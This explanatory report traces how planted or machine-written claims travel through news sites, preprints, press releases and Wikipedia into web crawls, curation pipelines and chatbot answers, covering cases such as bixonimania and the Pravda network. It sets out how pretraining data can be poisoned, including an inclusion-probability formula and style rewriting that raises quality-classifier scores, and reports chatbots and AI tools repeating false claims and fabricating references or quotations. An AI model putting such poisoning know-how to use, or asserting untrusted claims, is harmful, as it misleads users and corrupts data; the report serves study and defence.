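# How planted and machine-written claims reach AI training data through trusted sources

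## Planted text, training data and what makes a source trusted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train a model on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token a little better. Most of that text comes from the public web. No developer has the staff to read it all, so developers select it by signs that a computer can check quickly, such as the site a page comes from, the links that point to it, or its style.

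Anyone who can publish on the web can therefore try to get a claim into a model. Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change what a model does or says. Laundering means passing a claim through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and it appears to come from a reliable source. For example, a state broadcaster may pay for a press release that a local newspaper's website reprints, and a Wikipedia editor may then cite the newspaper. A crawler then collects the Wikipedia sentence, which cites the newspaper rather than the broadcaster. Poisoning doesn't require laundering, since a comment under a blog post may be enough to poison a dataset, and much laundering is aimed only at human readers.

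False or slanted text gets onto the web in three ways. First, some people plant it so that AI models will learn from it. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), concludes that this is almost certainly the purpose of the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in enormous volume. Second, states and companies publish such text for reasons unrelated to AI. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was barely two months old, the Russian state broadcaster RT ran an article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. That March, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN issued a press release for a documentary about the Iraq War. It is very unlikely that either broadcaster had training data in mind, yet a Meta model could later reproduce both texts almost word for word, along with the phone numbers of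 some public relations firms. Third, some websites carelessly fill their pages with machine-written articles that nobody checks, and publish invented dates or studies as a result.

Strictly speaking, only deliberately planted text is poisoning. A filter can hardly distinguish deliberate cases from accidental ones, because it works on the text and the web address, and neither shows intent.

### From web page to model

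The owner of a small news site decides what goes on its pages, whether outsiders can add comments, and whether to ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file of instructions that crawlers are free to ignore. Whoever runs the crawler makes the next decision. Very often that is Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages and gives the archive away in roughly monthly releases. The October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. New pages can enter the archive quickly. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that the crawl ran from 2 to 18 June and included 479 million addresses that the crawler had never visited before. The release came out four days later, on 22 June. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation report, cited in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), found that 64% of 47 language models used at least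 one filtered version of this archive.

After that, the developer decides what happens. Most developers don't disclose the details, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute turned 104 Common Crawl releases, the last from December 2024, into training data.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The page goes online | Site owner | |
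| Crawl | A program fetches and stores the page | Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Text extraction and rules | Software strips out menus and code; rules drop spam addresses, non-English text and very short or repetitive pages | Developer | 38.8 billion |
| Duplicate removal | Software deletes copies and near-copies | Developer | 9.7 billion |
| Selection | Small models sort pages by topic and quality, and the final mix favours high scores | Developer | 3.15 billion |

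About one document in eighty survived this curation pipeline, but that overstates how much distinct text was removed, because the starting figure counts captures. A page that Common Crawl visited in twelve different months can appear twelve times. About a third of the texts that remained after duplicate removal went into the mix. Exact copies made up two thirds of the pool that reached the duplicate-removal step, and the team kept the latest version of any near-copies it found. Reprinting an article unchanged on a hundred sites therefore adds little to its weight in a dataset of this kind, though it does give the crawler a hundred chances to find the text.

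A page can also drop out for reasons unrelated to its content. DFRLab looked up Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that redistribute state media, and found many of its sites in Common Crawl. The articles on those sites load only when a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so every archived copy that DFRLab opened contained no article text. Paid press releases on the same network's domains were plain text and were archived intact.

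The Olmo team pretrained its model on 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens of the best text with added mathematics, code and question-answering material, and one on long documents. This produces a base model, which continues any text but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Commercial laboratories go through much the same stages but do not publish their crawlers and filters, so the Olmo figures are a guide to open pipelines and only limited evidence about closed ones.

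### What "trusted" means in a pipeline

In practice, four signs mark a source as trusted. The clearest is that developers choose it by name. The Olmo team added a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia separately from its web crawl, alongside academic papers and computer code. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up only 0.04% of the training tokens. Any mistake in an article when the copy was made stayed in the copy, even if editors corrected it later.

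Links and votes are another sign of trust, and they take effect before any developer is involved. Burns, who works at Common Crawl, writes that its crawler uses two link scores to choose where to go. One is PageRank, which gives a domain a share of the score of every domain that links to it. The other is harmonic centrality, H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), where d(v,u) is the number of link hops between domain v and another domain u, and the sum runs over all other domains. A domain only a few hops from all the others scores high, and the crawler visits it more often. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* says that spammers can inflate PageRank with rings of pages that link to one another, and that harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate. Votes determine what goes into datasets such as OpenWebText, which collects pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes.

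A domain's reputation also matters, mostly because pipelines use blocklists to exclude some sites. The blocklist in *Olmo 3* targets spam and adult sites, as does the one in *CuraWeb* (2026), which cut a collection from 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion. There is no obvious reason for either list to include a propaganda site that is neither a spam site nor an adult site.

The last sign is resemblance to text already chosen as good, which a small model called a quality classifier scores. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that older filters used Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books as their examples of good text. OpenWebText was collected from links upvoted on Reddit, so Reddit votes from years earlier shaped what counted as good writing. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in Wikipedia's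 style, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tried. At the usual cut-off, the classifiers let through between 5% and a little over 7% of rewritten texts whose originals had scored too low. The two researchers concede that the rewriting model will have introduced some errors, but it is hard to see how errors would raise a quality score.

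None of these signs involves checking whether a claim is true. Some recent pipelines come closer. *CORTEX* (2026) lists factual accuracy among its ratings and marks it as missing from DCLM and C4, two well-known datasets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to grade web text, with 20% of the grade for safety and trustworthiness and 40% each for language and knowledge value. The model is given only the text, so it may catch a statement that conflicts with what it learned in training, but it has no basis for catching a fluent falsehood about an obscure court case.

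Signs that a source is trustworthy are still useful. A random sentence from Wikipedia is much more likely to be right than a random sentence from the web. But this is only a correlation, and it formed in text written by people who mostly had no reason to imitate those signs to influence web crawlers.

### Live search is a different route

Many chatbots fetch web pages when they answer. This is called live search, or retrieval, and it does not change the model's weights. Much of the public evidence about "poisoned" chatbots concerns only live search.

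The best-known case is a joke article that Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, posted on a personal website in February 2026. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, based on a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The subject was a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the search results. Schneier on Security soon discussed the episode in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). That title is misleading, because training cannot explain how the ranking spread within a day. Crawling and filtering data, then pretraining, post-training and releasing a model, takes longer than that.

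Later events also fit live search. By 25 February, a reader of that blog had quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that called the article deliberately fake and the championship nonexistent, so the answer had changed along with the web. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then published a competing claim to the title but did not displace Germain. Germain guesses she failed because several pages by then repeated the original ranking, including the BBC article that exposed it as false.

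A model can repeat a claim it did not learn in training. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) showed this by giving models invented documents about government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that any figure in an answer could come only from the document supplied. When the only relevant document was a piece of fan fiction or an anonymous rant, every model tested repeated its figures more than 35% of the time, despite instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources. The same models could correctly identify the better sources. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, and the error rates may well have fallen.

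Correction works differently on the two routes as well. An operator can fix the problem in live search by blocking the domain, but deleting a page does nothing to a model that has already trained on it. Post-training can weaken what a model learned in pretraining, so DFRLab's claim that the only fix is a full and very expensive retraining seems too strong. DFRLab is right, though, that nobody can simply remove the page from a trained model.

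Site owners can set separate rules for AI training and search. OpenAI uses one crawler for training, GPTBot, and another for search, OAI-SearchBot, and honours separate settings for each, but if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes. Its search system takes about a day to respond to a change in settings. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that Anthropic divides its crawlers in the same way, and that about 13% of 668,523 sampled sites had explicit rules for AI crawlers in September 2026.

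### What a memorisation test can show

Because a chatbot's answer proves little about its training, researchers usually use a memorisation test. They give a model the start of a known text, with live search off, and see whether it produces the rest. A model is very unlikely to produce a long, specific passage by chance. DFRLab ran the test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. It chose a base model because post-training tends to hide this sort of recall. When given the opening sentence of the RT article on Ukrainian laboratories, the model continued the article almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

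A model's ability to complete a passage doesn't prove that the exact passage was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (weights) and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages, mostly because the data still contained near-duplicates that the exact search had missed, or because the passages followed patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting. When the deletion also covered partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

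This matters less for tracing a planted claim, because a near-duplicate of an RT article is still RT's text, and a whole news article is far harder to guess than 25 tokens. But the test cannot identify how the text reached the model. The CGTN press release went out through a distribution service, so the model may have been trained on a copy from any site that carried it.

Negative results are even weaker evidence. DFRLab also tested Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, and could not reproduce any of its content, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages during 2023. DFRLab correctly concludes that pages in the archive are not guaranteed to be in the training data. But it would have got the same result if Meta had trained on each of those pages once and the model had memorised none of them. Recall also does not show that a model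 will assert what it recalls, because a base model that can finish RT's article may, after post-training, reject the article's claim when a user asks about it.

### Six conditions in a row

A planted claim can change an assistant's answers through training only if six things happen: someone publishes the claim, a page that crawlers visit and filters favour repeats it, a crawler captures the text, the curation pipeline keeps it, the model learns it in pretraining, and some effect remains after post-training.

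Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, write the middle of this chain as a formula for text that an outsider adds to somebody else's page:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The bar means "given that". Site owners control the first factor, crawler operators and developers the second, and developers the third; the outsider controls none of them directly. If any factor is zero, the document cannot enter the dataset. Graf and colleagues found this for automated advertisements, whose text, like that of Glassbridge's articles, is missing from the page that Common Crawl stores. If the product is small but not zero, volume can make up for it, because getting n documents into a dataset takes about n/p attempts when each has probability p of getting in.

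The factors are also related, which is why laundering matters so much. A claim that moves from an unknown site to a well-linked newspaper is more likely to be captured and to pass the filters. If an encyclopedia then cites the newspaper, the claim may enter the training data through a source selected by name.

Less research has examined the last step, from training data to a finished model's answers. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on data in which 0.1% of tokens came from planted text that favoured one company over a rival, then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the planted text raised that rate by 19 percentage points before further training and by 2.6 points after further training on ordinary conversations. Commercial models are hundreds of times larger and go through much heavier post-training.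 Outside the laboratory, there is evidence that the RT article reached Meta's base model, but DFRLab did not test beyond that stage.

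## News reports, press releases and research papers

A claim on an unknown website lacks most of the signs that crawlers and filters select for. Its author can imitate the style of a reliable source, but links and reputation must come from others. A claim usually gains these in stages. Someone posts it on their own page, then republishes it in a professional-looking form, such as a news article or a scientific paper. A writer at a reputable outlet repeats it without checking. Later writers cite only that outlet and never see the original, which may have looked suspicious.

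The case with the clearest dates is bixonimania, an eye disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented with colleagues in 2024. The dates suggest that the first chatbot answers about it came from live search, though it has become a standard example of poisoned training data.

### Bixonimania

Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease, bixonimania, to show students how text travels from the web into a language model. The disease supposedly came from the blue light of screens and turned the eyelids pink. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that her starting point was that developers rely on Common Crawl. She invented a university and a researcher because she expected both to count as good sources, and she spread the disease's name across blog posts. The team consulted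 physicians and patients beforehand to limit the risk of harm.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Blog posts about the disease appear on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | First chatbot answers treat it as real |
| 15 April 2024 | The team submits its first fake paper to preprints.org |
| 26 April 2024 | preprints.org posts that paper |
| 6 May 2024 | preprints.org posts a second fake paper |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the medical journal Cureus cites the disease |
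| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | The journal Nature reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | preprints.org withdraws the second fake paper |

The two papers were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), has an abstract, a methods section and a program that it claims detects the disease with 92% accuracy. It also contains the sentence "this entire paper is made up" and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder. The lead author, surnamed Izgubljenovic, has a joke name that translates roughly as "lying loser".

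Apart from the jokes, the paper contains errors that a reader could have noticed. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The evidence for the disease came from the people who had invented it. The reference list mixes ordinary work on image recognition with an article in a *Journal of Dermatological Rarities*, which doesn't seem to exist, and a Medium post marked "Fictional Reference".

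The preprint server still posted both papers, the first eleven days after submission and the second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), two days after. Nearly two years later it withdrew the second for "fabricated and non-authentic content". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the server has taken down both.

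Three dermatologists at a medical college in northern India described an invented disease as real in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). They examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). Patients with mild circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe circles averaged 6.6 hours. When discussing this result, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on the mechanism was under way. The invented disease would explain a correlation they had measured, which may be why nobody looked at it closely.

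That one sentence matters for training, despite its length, because it repeats the claim in a real study with real patients and leaves out the admission that the first preprint was made up. A model trained on the preprint would also have seen that admission. The Cureus paper is also in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers from which dataset builders have taken text in bulk. The Pile, a widely used training dataset from 2020, includes a large copy of the archive as it was at the time.

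Cureus retracted the paper after sixteen months, eight days before Nature's article appeared, so Nature's reporting may well have prompted the retraction. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the three dermatologists disagree with the decision. It does not contain the word "bixonimania". A training dataset would normally hold the paper and the notice as separate documents. Unless the stored copy of the paper is labelled as retracted, a model has little to connect the retraction with the claim.

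No one has documented the last step, in which someone cites only the Cureus paper. Journalists have reported that scientists cited the fake preprints, which suggests more than one paper, but they identify only the one in Cureus. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that other authors tried to cite the disease and that reviewers stopped them, but she concedes that nobody can know.

### Live search or training?

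The first chatbot answers came 29 days after the blog posts and two days before the team submitted its first preprint, so the preprints can't have caused them. Training on the blog posts almost certainly didn't cause them either, because a month is too short for that. The best explanation is that the chatbots found the blog posts through live search.

Planted claims may not explain every answer, because a chatbot asked about a nonexistent disease will sometimes play along. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", which it could have written without a source. Google's Gemini attributed the disease to excessive blue light, a cause that is much harder to guess from the name but easy to guess if the user mentioned blue light. Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the questions named the disease, while others described only discoloured eyelids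 and blue light.

The answer from Perplexity, a search engine that writes its replies from the pages it finds, is easier to trace. Heilig's commentary *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, on a blog of the Medical University of Vienna, dates it to 27 April 2024, the day after the first preprint appeared. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, a nurse.org article, Perplexity told a user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disease. The preprint gives a rate of one in 90,000, which by coincidence also comes to 90,000 people in a world population of about 8.1 billion. The preprint was only a day old, so Perplexity can't have learned the figure from it in training, but it could have found the figure in the preprint or in a blog post, such as the one titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

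Bixonimania was also a data void, since no doctor had written that it did not exist. A false page about conjunctivitis would be one among thousands of accurate ones. When Osmanovic Thunström described only her supposed symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

Answers from 2025 are harder to explain, because newer models could by then have trained on the blog posts, the preprints or the Cureus paper. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more confident. This is plausible whether the claim reached them through training or live search, since a journal article may pass more training-data filters and rank higher in search results. In the interview, however, she does not give a count of answers before and after the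 citation, or any results with live search switched off. A memorisation test on the preprint's odd text could have helped show whether the models had trained on it.

Since Nature's article, most pages about bixonimania describe it as fake, and several chatbots have changed their answers accordingly. A model trained today would probably learn that the condition is fake along with its name, so testing one would reveal less about the original hoax.

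Some coverage of the hoax has introduced new errors. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in an incident database, calls the false answers a direct consequence of the models' "training data and response generation processes". A label on the page discloses that a language model wrote this explanation. The part about training data is very probably wrong for the earliest answers. A nurse.org headline claims ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but nothing in the article supports that number. A filter that checks domains and style would be unlikely to reject either page.

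### How much the format matters

Osmanovic Thunström expected preprints to carry little weight, because almost anyone can post one. In a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether language models accept false medical claims more readily when the text looks professional. They gave 20 models false claims in different formats. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, the models accepted and elaborated on the claims more often in clinical formats, such as a hospital discharge note, than in social media posts. Omar attributes the difference to text that looks "professional and written as a doctor writes". ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), a Slovak television report on bixonimania, presents the study as evidence of the same weakness that the fake disease exposed.

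Format may not explain the whole difference between discharge notes and social media posts, because the two tend to contain different kinds of claims. A wrong dose in an otherwise correct note is harder to spot than a folk remedy. Separating the effect of format from the effect of content would require comparing identical claims in both formats.

The false claims were also in the models' input, so the study tested how models treat text they are given, as in live search, and not what they learn from such text in pretraining. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting web pages in Wikipedia's style raised the pages' scores from quality classifiers, which are used to filter training data. A professional-looking falsehood thus has a better chance of getting through the filter, and separately a better chance of being accepted as true when a chatbot finds it by search. Neither experiment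 tested whether it also affects a model's weights more than the same falsehood in casual prose.

### Fabrication inside the journals

Some false claims start in a journal. In 2025 a journal retracted a case report of "Tin Man syndrome", about a young man with no symptoms whose heart was supposedly in the wrong place. The retraction notice gives missing documentation as the reason, but the author admitted that the report was fake, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows such cases, lists five more retracted case studies with the same corresponding author, on subjects from lung cancer to headaches.

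A case report is easy to fake convincingly because it describes a single patient whom readers can't examine. Five of the six also described conditions that sound ordinary to a non-specialist. They contained no obvious sign of fabrication, such as a reference to Starfleet Academy, that a model could have detected in training.

Invented references are a larger problem by volume, and most are accidental. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. In an earlier audit of open-access papers in PubMed Central, the same researchers flagged thousands of references they suspected were fabricated. Typically, the title and authors' names were plausible, but the identifier led to an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the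 30 references were fabricated.

Such references also appear outside medicine. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of citations to nonexistent works, refers to press coverage of fake citations in a prominent US government report on children's health and of AI errors in a law firm's court filing.

Unlike the citation of bixonimania, which pointed to a source that existed, a fabricated reference cites a work that doesn't exist. If a second author copies the reference without looking it up, a later search for the title will find two papers citing it, which can make the work look real. The audit documents fabricated references in published papers but doesn't trace them into a training dataset. That step is plausible because PubMed Central has been a source of training text. A model could then learn a nonexistent title from several papers and suggest it to another author, but this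 loop is still a hypothesis.

### Fake outlets and paid press releases

Journalists work to shorter deadlines than journal editors, and propagandists can produce stories that look professionally reported. Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation, often begins with a video of a supposed whistleblower, then passes the story to a website that imitates a local newspaper. In November 2023 an obscure YouTube channel accused associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of buying two yachts for $75 million. DC Weekly, a site that posed as a Washington news outlet, ran the story. Researchers at Clemson University traced its spread, and the BBC found that both yachts were still for sale. By December, members of the US Congress were mentioning yachts in arguments about aid to Ukraine.

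The claim's path from a video to a fake newspaper to politicians is well documented in this case. It is unclear whether the claim changed anyone's vote, since opponents of the aid had plenty of other reasons to vote against it. Real newspapers then had to report the claim to debunk it, so the accusation and the correction appeared on the same reputable pages.

The evidence about chatbots is again mostly about search. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false stories from a network of fake local newspapers linked to the same operation. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers and sometimes cited the fake newspapers as sources. Such a citation suggests that the chatbot had fetched the page, or another page that mentioned it, but isn't evidence that the story was in the training data.

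Someone can plant a claim on a news site through a press release without having to fool a reporter. Distribution services have arrangements with news sites to publish releases automatically, often in a separate section that no editor reads. In 2023 the security firm Mandiant described a pro-Beijing campaign that used such services to place articles on subdomains of American news outlets. A subdomain is a part of a site with its own prefix, such as "markets" before the newspaper's address. A crawler that scores whole domains will credit the release with other sites' links to the newspaper's journalism.

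The evidence is also strongest for press releases, because the Llama base model that DFRLab tested could reproduce CGTN's release. The model could have learned the release from any site that carried it, so nobody knows whether a newspaper's reputation helped it get into the training data.

### Invented experts and machine-written articles

Editors at established outlets have also accepted made-up stories from people who had no political aim. In August 2025 the trade magazine Press Gazette reported that Wired and Business Insider had removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance writer who apparently did not exist. An editor at another magazine had become suspicious when Blanchard proposed a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that the editor could not find on any map. Wired had already published an article by Blanchard about couples who married inside the video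 game Minecraft.

A few months earlier, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer had printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelancer had produced the list with a chatbot and not checked it, and a syndication company had supplied it to both papers. Staff reporters can miss such errors too. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it attributed quotations made up by an AI tool to a real software developer.

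People often invent experts to get links from news sites. Press Gazette reported in 2025 that it could not confirm that Barbara Santini existed. Several national outlets had quoted her as a psychologist, and her profile led to an online sex shop. A newspaper that quotes such an expert will often link to the expert's employer, which raises the employer's site in search results and also counts towards Common Crawl's link scores. People who want customers from Google can therefore make their site more likely to enter training data without having considered it.

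Publication is well documented in all these cases, and removal or correction usually is too, but there is no evidence showing whether models were trained on the texts. Wired's Minecraft article was online for about three months, long enough for several of Common Crawl's crawls, but Press Gazette was investigating a hoax on editors and had no reason to check whether Common Crawl had collected the article. A Wikipedia editor might also have cited the article before Wired removed it, and other journalists might then have relied on Wikipedia.

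## Wikipedia and the sites that imitate it

Under Wikipedia's rules, an editor looks for a reliable publication that makes a claim rather than investigating whether the claim is true. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains this policy, called verifiability: a claim should come with a source, and a reader who opens the source should find the claim there. (Wiki Education is a non-profit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia as editors.) The policy works well against people who simply make things up, but it works badly once a newspaper has printed the invention, because editors can then cite the newspaper. It also requires a source only for quotations and for claims that someone has disputed or probably would, so a dull, plausible detail can stay in an article for years without one.

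Volunteers enforce the policy. On the English edition, most edits appear immediately. Programs undo obvious vandalism, some editors watch recent changes, and others review new articles. These checks usually catch obscenities but often miss wrong dates, because a patroller would have to look them up. Wikipedia asks search engines not to list a new article until a reviewer has passed it or 90 days have gone by, but the copies of Wikipedia that AI developers download also contain unreviewed articles.

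Chatbots have also made it harder for patrollers to judge newcomers by their writing. Sage Ross, a longtime editor and Wiki Education's chief technology officer, told a panel in September 2026 that editors used to look for coherent writing that showed knowledge of the subject. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross added that people promoting a person or a product once had to work at the encyclopedia's neutral tone and can now produce it without effort. Rich clients could always pay someone to do that work. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (2026), an article in Wikipedia's own newspaper, Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues relay a New York Times report that the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein hired people who used networks of fake accounts to slip changes past administrators. They doubt the Times's claim that the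 team also tried to hack those administrators' accounts.

Editors of the English-language Wikipedia keep a public list of sources they have repeatedly argued about, with a verdict on each. In 2017 they ruled out citing the Daily Mail for most purposes. The list can only include sites that somebody has noticed, and one language edition's verdicts do not bind the others. The United States sanctioned the Moscow-based Strategic Culture Foundation in 2021 for working with Russian intelligence. According to a Bloomberg investigation, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), reports a year later found references to the foundation on Wikipedia pages in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages. Several editions have also cited sites in the Pravda network.

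The lists can be far behind, as a French count suggests. Next, a French technology news site, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely machine-written. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. Some of these references may support true statements, since a machine-written site may paraphrase real news, but there is often no reporter behind the source. In *IA et faux médias*, Truong (2026) announced on 12 November that Wikimedia France and Next would fight these sites together with a moderation tool. Volunteers are spending December on 31 of the sites, one for each day, which will leave more than 2,100.

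Good citations also stop working when news pages disappear. Editors then link to copies in the Internet Archive, which holds more than 2.6 million news articles that Wikipedia links to. Bluerasberry and colleagues report that The New York Times and The Guardian now limit the Archive's access, largely because they fear AI companies will scrape their articles from it. In future, an editor who wants to check an old citation to either newspaper may find no copy of the article.

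### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, one source looks like several because later writers copied it without saying so. On Wikipedia, this happens when an editor adds a claim with no source, a journalist copies it without mentioning Wikipedia, and another editor then cites the journalist's article for the claim. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

As a private joke, a student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, in 2008 to say that it was also called the Brazilian aardvark. In June 2010 The Independent, the Daily Express, Metro and The Daily Telegraph all used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. Each newspaper wrote its own version, so a program that removes duplicates from training data would probably have kept all four. Wikipedia's article later cited the Telegraph as its source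 for the name. By the time The New Yorker told the story in May 2014, the name had also appeared in a book from the University of Chicago and a scholarly work from Cambridge. This repetition could make the false claim true, because a nickname becomes real once enough people use it.

In 2009 someone changed Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, to say that it came out in 1991. The BBC repeated the year in a 2011 article. People who asked primary sources kept getting 1989 as the answer, but the wrong year was hard to remove because Wikipedia treated the BBC as a reliable source and didn't accept private correspondence as evidence. Editors restored the right year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, covered the mistake in 2019 and gave them a source to cite. A developer who copied Wikipedia at most points in those ten years would have got the wrong year,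 with a BBC citation attached.

### Ten years of invented Russian history

Both of those errors were a few words long, but hoaxes can be much larger. Between 2012 and 2022, a user called Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles about medieval Russia on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, and much of what they described never happened. The best-known article described a great silver mine at Kashin that Russian princes had supposedly fought over. Zhemao claimed to have a degree in Russian history, used extra accounts to vouch for the work, and cited Russian books that few Chinese editors could read.

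In June 2022 a Chinese novelist known as Yifan, who was looking for story ideas, tried to follow the references in Zhemao's articles. Russian speakers told Yifan that some of the cited pages or editions did not exist. Zhemao then confessed that she was a housewife who knew no Russian and had made things up to fill gaps in machine translations.

The Chinese edition has more than a million articles and is small only compared with the English one, but mainland China's censors have blocked it since 2015, cutting off most of its likely editors. Size can't fully explain why the hoax lasted, because the English edition had a fictional inventor of the toaster, Alan MacMasters, for about as long, and newspapers repeated that story. The Chinese case stands out because one person could add so much on one subject before anyone who read the relevant language checked it.

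These articles very probably reached multilingual BERT, an early language model from 2018. Google trained it on the text of the hundred largest Wikipedias, including the Chinese one, and Zhemao had been writing for six years by then. But BERT was built for tasks such as sorting and matching text, so its training on the Kashin mine article is little evidence of whether a later chatbot would describe the mine.

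### Machine-written articles

Zhemao took ten years to write 200 articles, and a chatbot could draft that many in an afternoon. In their 2024 paper *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff made an early estimate of how many new articles were machine-written. They used two detectors, with thresholds set so that each wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles, about one percentage point of which would be expected even if people had written them all. Brooks and colleagues still treat their figures as lower bounds, because detectors miss much machine-written text, particularly after a person has edited it.

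Some of the most detailed later figures come from Wiki Education, whose programmes supply about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 3,078 articles written through those programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, just under 6%, and none from before ChatGPT's release. The flagged share had risen every term. Staff expected about a quarter of participants to add AI text to articles in the autumn of 2025, but after training and automatic warnings, 5% did.

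By mid-2026 Pangram was flagging just above 10% of what the students added. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises rather than live articles, so this figure isn't comparable with the 5%. The flagged share has clearly fallen since early 2025, but it is harder to say how much of that reflects a real fall in machine-written text. Wiki Education admits that it cannot measure what Pangram misses, and students who know that a detector will check their work have a reason to disguise machine-written text. The students are also supervised beginners, so their rate can't be applied to the whole encyclopedia.

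The share of AI text seems to be higher on the wider web than on Wikipedia. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites an estimate that about 35% of new English pages in the Internet Archive were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Because it includes AI-assisted text, that estimate covers a broader category than the Wikipedia figures.

About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking the 178 flagged articles. They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the articles had any. More than two thirds failed verification because the cited source, though real and relevant, did not contain the information. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes a machine-written passage in the article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, that cites German and French works. Both works exist, but they are off the subject, and the French one is about a different species.

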